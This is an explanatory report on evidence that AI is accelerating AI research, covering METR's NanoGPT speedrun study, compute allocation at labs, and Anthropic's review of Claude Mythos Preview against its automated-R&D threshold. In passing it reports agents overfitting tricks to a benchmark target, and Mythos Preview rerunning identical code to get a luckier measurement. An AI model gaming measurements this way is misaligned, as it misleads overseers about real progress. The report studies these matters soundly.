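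Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time, but it does report that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), which had previously taken people months. The largest training speed-ups were at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up one type of model about fourfold. Their code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

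A claim by OpenAI bears more directly on cycle time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the company's July statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They also point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution. Outsiders can't check the saving without knowing how long the work would otherwise have taken.

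### A 52-fold speed-up on a test program

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

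Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code ran at less than 2% of the speed the same chips could reach. A company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to fix such slow code first. If its code already runs at half the attainable speed, further optimization can at most double that speed.

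The comparison between models is more useful, since they all had the same task. But the raw figures overstate the difference, because speed-ups multiply. Opus 4's 3-fold speed-up is 1.6 doublings and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is 5.7, so the newer model achieved between three and four times as many doublings. The human figure of 4 times covers only a day's work, and a person with several weeks would presumably achieve a much larger speed-up.

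### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have been tuning its code since May 2024. Contestants in this public competition train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts unseen text to a set standard, and the fastest time wins. METR (2026) reviewed the first 77 records and found that contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026.

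Some of these improvements also work on much larger models. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. But METR cautions that many tricks that help a model with 124 million parameters probably won't help one a thousand times larger. Testing an idea on the small model takes minutes, while testing a new pre-training method at full scale may cost a laboratory millions of dollars in compute.

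In July 2026, METR (2026) used the speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would make equal progress if each spent that amount. The agent would make more progress on smaller budgets, and the person would make more on larger ones.

METR first estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. METR then let six models work alone on the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds, for up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of chips.

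Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will pick up some lucky results. When METR timed the apparent improvements again, the ones from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a total gain of about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% gain.

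The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's roughly 1% gain. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way to load data. But much of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs", and some tricks were too closely fitted to this one target, such as stopping as soon as a model reached it.

The dollar values are uncertain because they depend on how much a 1% improvement is assumed to cost when people do the work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of most agents' costs, though METR doubts a cheaper setup would have led to larger gains. The Decoder adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5 might do better, and that the study leaves out people and AI working together, which is the usual arrangement.

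The size of the gain is more reliable than the horizon. Mythos Preview made untuned code 52 times faster, while Opus 4.8 improved heavily tuned code by about 1.5%. The models differ, but how well the code was already tuned probably explains most of the gap.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents can improve on expert work and then stall. They compare the undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the low ones, which it picks quickly and cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

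$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples, and $r_A$ is 1 and $r_H$ is 0.1 for each $10,000 spent. The table shows what share of the apples each would pick alone.

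| Spending | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $20,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $40,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $80,000 | 30% | 55% |

In this example, the expenditure horizon is about $34,000, the spending level above which people outperform the agent. Doubling the agent's budget from $40,000 to $80,000 adds less than one percentage point, so running an agent twice does not replace hiring a second person.

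The cheapest plan is to use the agent first and switch to people once another dollar buys as much progress from them as from the agent, which happens here at about $13,500. People then start with the agent's improvements already made, but they find the remaining ones at the same proportional rate as before.

If this is right, each new model generation brings a one-off jump as its agents find improvements that earlier agents couldn't. The rate of progress then depends partly on how often new generations arrive, so a shorter cycle would itself speed up progress, provided each generation still expanded the range of improvements agents can find by as much.

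Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real progress would look smoother than in their model, because new models come out often and human discoveries can create new openings for agents. Their model also leaves out the help that AI gives to people doing their own research, which could raise the human rate permanently.

The model helps explain why agents do better on code that has had less optimization. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on a small training program that he had already tuned by hand. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. METR's agents gained far less on the NanoGPT speedrun, where dozens of people and a few agents had already found many of the easy improvements.

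The plateau may be less abrupt than the model implies, though. In METR's runs, the better agents gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars. Returns still diminished steeply, but without a sharp cut-off.

### Why a burst of progress may not last

Agents will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", a period of faster progress that ends even though the agents are still improving.

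One reason is that some parts can only improve so much. A kernel that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve.

Amdahl's law gives another reason: the parts that AI doesn't improve come to dominate the cost. If training consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency $A$ follows

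$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose they start out equally expensive and AI keeps doubling the efficiency of the second. The first doubling raises overall efficiency by 33%, the next by 20%, the third by 11% and the fourth by 6%. Overall efficiency can never reach more than twice its starting level unless someone also improves the first process.

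A laboratory early in such a spurt would see real, rapid gains from AI and might wrongly expect them to continue. To judge whether the gains will last, it would need to know which parts of training are improving and how much of the remaining cost those parts account for. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run efficiently, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test.

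### Which kinds of discovery have sped up

If AI were greatly speeding up the search for better algorithms, public records might show it. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for faster progress in three fields, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

The clearest change is in the discovery of security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics has probably sped up as well, though progress in it is harder to count. In 2026, people using AI solved three problems from well-known lists of open questions.

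METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the field closest to training code. It examined seven long-running efforts, including the chess program Stockfish, the NanoGPT speedrun and a contest to train an image classifier. Some are weak tests. For example, the data for one commercial solver end in 2025, and a text-compression contest has had no new record since October 2023. Progress on NanoGPT sped up in September 2025, however, and contestants may have used AI without saying so.

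Ease of checking alone can't explain this pattern, because optimisation contests are also easy to score. One possible explanation, based on the apple-picking model, is that old software may contain many flaws that nobody has looked for, while contestants have already found most of the easy improvements to record-setting code. Money may also matter, since Anthropic has offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws.

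Laboratories may also be keeping algorithmic improvements secret. METR notes that Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 can help with frontier model development, including pre-training pipelines. Public contestants may therefore get less help than Anthropic's researchers.

Much AI research has no score to optimise. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

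The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems.

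Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the work they reviewed. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, so the test doesn't show how people would have done in the same time. It also doesn't show how much faster the authors would have finished their own papers if they had chosen the direction and left the engineering to agents.

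## How laboratories divide their compute and why it limits the speed-up

An experiment needs chips to run on, however quickly AI agents write it, and a laboratory has a limited number to divide among experiments, final training runs, the agents themselves and paying customers. A laboratory can also release a model sooner, or make it better, just by moving chips from one use to another.

### What OpenAI spent on compute in 2024

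Epoch AI used press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models) and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which brings the research cost to $2 billion. It added this to the training figure, because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between the two, and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

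Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $400 million. For most other models, Epoch estimated the number of calculations in the training run and converted it into dollars.

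The final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, about 10% of R&D compute spending. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and other development work.

The 10% is approximate, but it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs took a minority of the money. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share would be about 8%. At the top of every range for GPT-4.5, that run alone would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total. But the investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of that year.

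Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

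Evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai is mixed on whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's higher share of compute spent on final training runs also depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without that estimate, the share falls to about 12%.

These are shares of spending, not of calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending. Final runs can also take up much of the calendar time, as GPT-4.5's did, lasting three to five and a half months.

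### GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

A newer model generation can use less compute in its final training run than the one before it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 but scored about 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scaling up GPT-5's post-training would have taken more time and compute, and Epoch thinks OpenAI chose not to wait because of strong market pressure.

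If Epoch is right, OpenAI chose a smaller training run so that it could release sooner. That decision would have shortened the cycle whether or not AI helped with the research.

Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing its predecessor, even though its final training run was smaller, because the total includes experiments. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was heading for about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. Comparing only the final runs would leave out the increased spending on finding out what to train, and could wrongly suggest that OpenAI needed less compute to make progress. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger final runs with GPT-6, once it had worked out how to scale up post-training productively.

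### Four uses for the same chips

Each use of compute contributes to future models in its own way.

| Use | What more compute makes possible | OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | More or larger tests of new methods | About $4.5 billion |
| Final training runs | A larger model, more training or a shorter run | About $0.5 billion |
| Research agents | More AI labour | No separate figure |
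| Serving customers | Revenue, which can pay for more chips | $1.8 billion |

Research agents are the newest large use of laboratory compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference (running coding models for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting or final share, but a 100-fold rise means it started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would have taken very little compute from experiments, while a rise from 0.2% to 20% would have left agents using a fifth of research compute.

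OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), rose only about 22-fold over the same period. The two figures may not cover the same work, since OpenAI also describes growing use in sales, marketing and finance. Staff may also have switched to larger models that need more compute per token. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

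A laboratory that gives more chips to agents gets more labour but has fewer chips left to test the agents' ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add that this labour loses value if compute for agents grows much faster than the human workforce, because some of the work still needs people.

Research and customers compete for the same chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes demand for the company's models as growing faster than its capacity. It also describes AI helping to run the models more efficiently, which has little to do with research labour. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the code that runs OpenAI's models, which together with related improvements cut the cost of serving them by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for the main one to check, and made text generation over 15% more efficient.

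Cutting OpenAI's 2024 inference bill by 20% would have saved $360 million, a little less than it spent on final training runs that year. Savings like this could pay for many more experiments, but a company that can't meet customer demand may use the spare chips to serve more customers.

### How moving chips can look like faster research

A laboratory with 100,000 chips for R&D might use 25,000 for a final training run that takes 120 days and 75,000 for experiments. If it moved 25,000 chips from experiments to the final run, and training speed doubled with the number of chips, the run would take 60 days and the model would be ready two months earlier. The laboratory could instead keep the run at 120 days and train with twice as much compute, which would probably make the model better.

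A laboratory can release a model early, or release an unusually good one, without any research help from AI, by moving a third of its experiment chips to the training run. That leaves fewer chips for experiments during the run, so the laboratory may learn less for the next model, which might then be disappointing.

Laboratories can make such changes quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026. OpenAI concluded that "compute remains valuable and flexible" when new controls come in.

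A growing budget lets a laboratory run more experiments without shrinking its final training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If prices and the division of compute among uses stayed the same, that would pay for three times as many experiments and for final runs three times as large.

### How far labour can replace experiments

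Suppose that AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour, but the number of chips for experiments stays the same. How much more research gets done depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which Demirer and colleagues also used for the stages of software production. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with the formula

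$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $F$ is effective research effort, $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. Below 1, labour and compute are complements, so having more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes.

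The table gives both inputs equal weight, starts them both at 1 and keeps compute fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could not quite double research effort. The rows differ modestly when labour increases tenfold but very widely when it increases a hundredfold, so the elasticity will matter more as agents take on more of the work. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used to convert researcher output into research speed, is equivalent to an elasticity of 1 with slightly more weight on labour. It gives a speed-up of about 3.5 times for a tenfold increase in labour.

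Progress may also rise by less than effort does. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when many work in parallel, and for ideas becoming harder to find as methods improve.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys far more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute is probably a good substitute for staff. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and chip rental prices and training compute came from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements.

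In the baseline specification, research depends on total compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this evidence, labour can replace a good deal of compute.

The alternative specification counts experiments close in size to the best current models. A laboratory that buys ten times as much research compute can run no more of these if its models also need ten times as much compute to train. Computation became much cheaper over the period, but models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace these experiments with staff. Under this specification, the estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour was −0.10. The model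 does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour would raise research effort 4.6 times at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, but would not raise it at an elasticity of zero. The same 27 observations therefore support a large speed-up from AI labour if researchers need compute in general, and no speed-up if they need experiments near the frontier.

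The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch's estimate implies that other R&D used about nine times as much compute as final runs. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not change the estimated elasticity, because the error would shift all of a company's observations equally. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be biased. The experiments version is especially vulnerable, because assuming a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

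The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the two weak complements instead of strong substitutes. The elasticity in the experiments version stayed near zero under the same change.

Theorists have still not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of AI taking over AI research. The model leaves out experimental compute and how laboratories divide their chips, though the paper acknowledges that a shortage of experiments could hold back progress. A better answer would need experiments that directly vary how much compute researchers have.

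### Discoveries that only pay off at scale

There is more direct evidence that some discoveries need large experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance.

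Together, the tested improvements increased training efficiency less than 10-fold. Adding other papers' estimates for untested methods still left the total gain below 100-fold. The tested improvements also overlapped, so combining them gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at several model sizes. Most improvements helped small and large models about equally. The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the transformer a roughly 350-fold advantage.

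A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data also produced a gain that grew with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together account for 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total is about 3,400-fold, which leaves part of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted statistical models to published results and found instead that changes in how performance improves with size had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly, by varying it themselves, whereas compute budgets and methods improved together in the historical record. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters. The figure of 350 is therefore a very long extrapolation, and small errors in the trend would change it a lot. Their work also stops at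 2023, before reasoning models and the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

If gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, they are weaker evidence of faster research. Suppose a laboratory discovers nothing new and only buys more compute to train larger and larger transformers of the same design. Its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, by Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, but not at all when measured against a simpler transformer.

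### Choosing smaller and fewer experiments

Better researchers might need less compute. Whitfill and Wu note that labour can replace experiments if researchers design them more carefully, choose more promising ideas or learn more from small tests. If a small test predicts the result of a full-size one, a laboratory that has enough compute for one full-size experiment could instead run 1,000 at a thousandth of the size.

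AI that improved these predictions would relax the compute limit. In the case above, with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.8. If AI also let researchers learn as much from experiments half the size, the same chips could run twice as many, and effort would rise by a factor of 3.3 instead.

There is some evidence that laboratories could make progress with less compute. In an early study, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, which suggests that they could help researchers skip some failed experiments. Companies with few chips also do surprisingly well. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a follower can learn from the leader's results which ideas are worth trying, so DeepSeek's success does not show that OpenAI could have made its own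 discoveries with so few chips.

Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published influential rules for dividing compute between model size and data, which recommended putting too little into data as models grew. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. At that size, the 2020 rules are about as efficient as the better ones that replaced them in 2022, and they become less efficient only in larger models. Comparing the two directly on small models would therefore not have exposed the flaw, though more careful thought might have exposed it sooner.

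Some ideas are easier to miss in small experiments than others. The transformer was already about 8 times as efficient in Gundlach and colleagues' small tests, so a competent researcher would have noticed its promise, though not its full value. The same researcher would be more likely to miss an idea that looks useless at small scale. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made a related mistake when they dropped promising directions after trials on small or artificial datasets.

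Research labour can therefore probably replace many routine experiments, such as tests of small improvements that work at any size, but not the large runs needed to confirm whether a new method works at the frontier. A laboratory with excellent AI researchers might choose its small tests better and still have to wait for a few large runs in each cycle.

### Delays that more labour cannot remove

Once a laboratory has fixed its design, the length of a training run is a matter of arithmetic:

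$$\text{seconds} = \frac{\text{total calculations}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training code achieves. Denain and Wu use a peak of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second for each chip and assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. A hypothetical run of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations on 70,000 of these chips would last about 223 days at 15% utilisation and 96 days at 35%. Engineers or agents who raised utilisation from 15% to 35% would save about four months, but the run would still take 33 days at 100% utilisation.

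To go below that, the laboratory has to change the run itself. Research labour can shorten training mainly through better algorithms, which may reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Training won't get shorter, however, if the laboratory uses the saving to make a stronger model instead. A company may also settle for a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Work after training also delays a model's release. GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, but OpenAI did not release the model until February 2025. More labour could have shortened some of the work in those last five months, but it could not have made the chips finish the training run sooner.

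The remaining option is to add chips, which someone has to manufacture, install and power. AI can help design chips and plan data centres, but it can't get a factory built or a power connection installed within one development cycle.

For now, a laboratory can also take a larger share of existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute does not go to frontier developers, and reports that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting is faster than building, but it only moves chips from one user to another. Epoch argues that for scaling to continue, the world would have to build computing capacity at an accelerating rate, when companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure. Gundlach and colleagues add that shortages of chips or energy could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, because researchers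 would have fewer chances to test new methods at the scale where they produce gains.

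## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

A shortage of chips explains why AI might speed up research less than it speeds up researchers, but it does not show how large the speed-up has been. Anthropic tried to work that out in April 2026, after its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the company's earlier trend. It had to decide whether AI help was the reason, and concluded that human researchers were responsible. Outsiders can check some of its reasoning, but not the most important part.

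### The threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic describes a doubling as roughly "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one".

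The doubling counts only if the automation of AI research causes it. A company that doubles its pace by hiring people and buying chips has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, before progress becomes extremely fast.

Anthropic starts by measuring its overall pace of progress. It reasons that if the pace has not risen, it can be fairly sure AI has not sped up progress. This does not follow if progress would have slowed without AI, since AI's help might then be keeping the pace steady. A steady trend is still good evidence against runaway progress, which may be what worries Anthropic most.

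### METR's objections to the February verdict

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had relied mainly on the other half of the threshold, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models could not replace researchers. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the automated tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate, although METR agreed that the risk was very low.

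The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have answered "unlikely".

Five participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought that following up only on worrying answers could bias the results towards low risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. The survey's wording could have had a similar effect, because one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

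METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

A more basic objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. If choosing the direction took a tenth of researchers' time, they could in principle do the same work up to ten times as fast, provided they had enough chips. But the AI could not replace them, so a survey about replacing researchers could miss the acceleration.

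METR's review does not cover Mythos Preview. For that model, Anthropic's main reason was again that the model could not replace the company's researchers, but Anthropic also measured how fast its models were improving.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, mostly from internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. It kept only the models that had set a new company record, then fitted one line to their scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to their scores after it. The change in pace is the later slope divided by the earlier one. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises the method and lists the slopes for the three breakpoints that Anthropic tried.

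| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio would mean that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months. But the line after that breakpoint depends on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. Their scores were about 153 and 161, read by eye from Anthropic's chart. That 8-point gain would have taken about six months at the old rate. The fitted slope implies a gain of about 11 points, perhaps because the lines do not pass exactly through the scores.

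The ratio is also sensitive to the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope after Opus 4.6 would have been half as steep and the ratio would have been about 2.1. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public, so it may have announced the model earlier in development than usual.

Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to give an accurate measure of such a capable model. Anthropic found that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method. It considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty.

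Later figures suggest a smaller jump. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line, which then had a slope of 13.6 points a year. That is about five months ahead of the trend. Ramez Naam says he converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale with help from a Claude model and got a less impressive result. His conversion may contain errors, because at least one score in his chart, for Claude 3 Opus, does not match the public figure.

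### Anthropic's case that people caused it

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people who developed the new model. The company says the AI models of the time gave them no significant help with the advances it could identify. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but admits that this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the advances are commercially sensitive.

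The interviews are good evidence about who had the main ideas but weaker evidence about how much faster the work went, because a researcher can correctly remember having an idea without AI and still underestimate how much time agents saved in testing it. METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

Anthropic also followed up on early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major independent research contributions. The contributions were real, but smaller than they first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is a reason to distrust first impressions, though Anthropic notes that it checked only claims of success. The check would therefore have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

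Anthropic also argues that the jump shows how fast the company worked while it was building Mythos Preview with help from older models, so any acceleration caused by Mythos Preview itself could appear only in later models. This is correct, but it means the index can reveal a feedback loop only after at least one more round of development. If AI did cause the jump, the models responsible were ones Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold.

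Anthropic relied mainly on daily use to judge what Mythos Preview could contribute in future. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, observed their work and concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example of its failings, the model ran about 160 extra experiments after optimising some code. Most repeated identical code to get a better measurement by chance.

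Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the task was unusually easy to check, and the model was still poor at judging its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident about this than for any earlier model.

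### A larger model as the explanation

Anthropic may also have made the jump by training a larger model. R&D World reports that Anthropic charged partners five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for its Opus models, which suggests that the model takes more compute to run. If the earlier models on the trend line were smaller, adding a larger one can bend the line upwards even if research has not sped up.

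Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, expected that larger or better pre-training had contributed substantially to Mythos Preview's jump above Anthropic's own trend. He speculated, based on the company's total supply of compute, that it had used about 10²⁷ calculations to train the model. That is roughly what the industry's long-running trend in training compute would predict, so it would explain the jump only if Anthropic's earlier models had used less compute than the industry trend.

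Opus 4.7 somewhat supports the size explanation, since it was only one point above the old trend line. If Anthropic had found methods that sped up progress on every model, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. But Anthropic may have settled the design of Opus 4.7 before the new methods were ready.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with a rival. The trend in the best score from any company on Epoch's public index shows no similar bend, and OpenAI had set most of those records. When a company closes the gap with the leader, its own trend line bends upwards even if the industry's pace hasn't changed.

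AI could have helped under any of these explanations. For instance, agents could have written much of the code for a larger training run. Anthropic claims only that AI did not double the pace, which is consistent with a substantial contribution.

### Fourfold output and twofold progress

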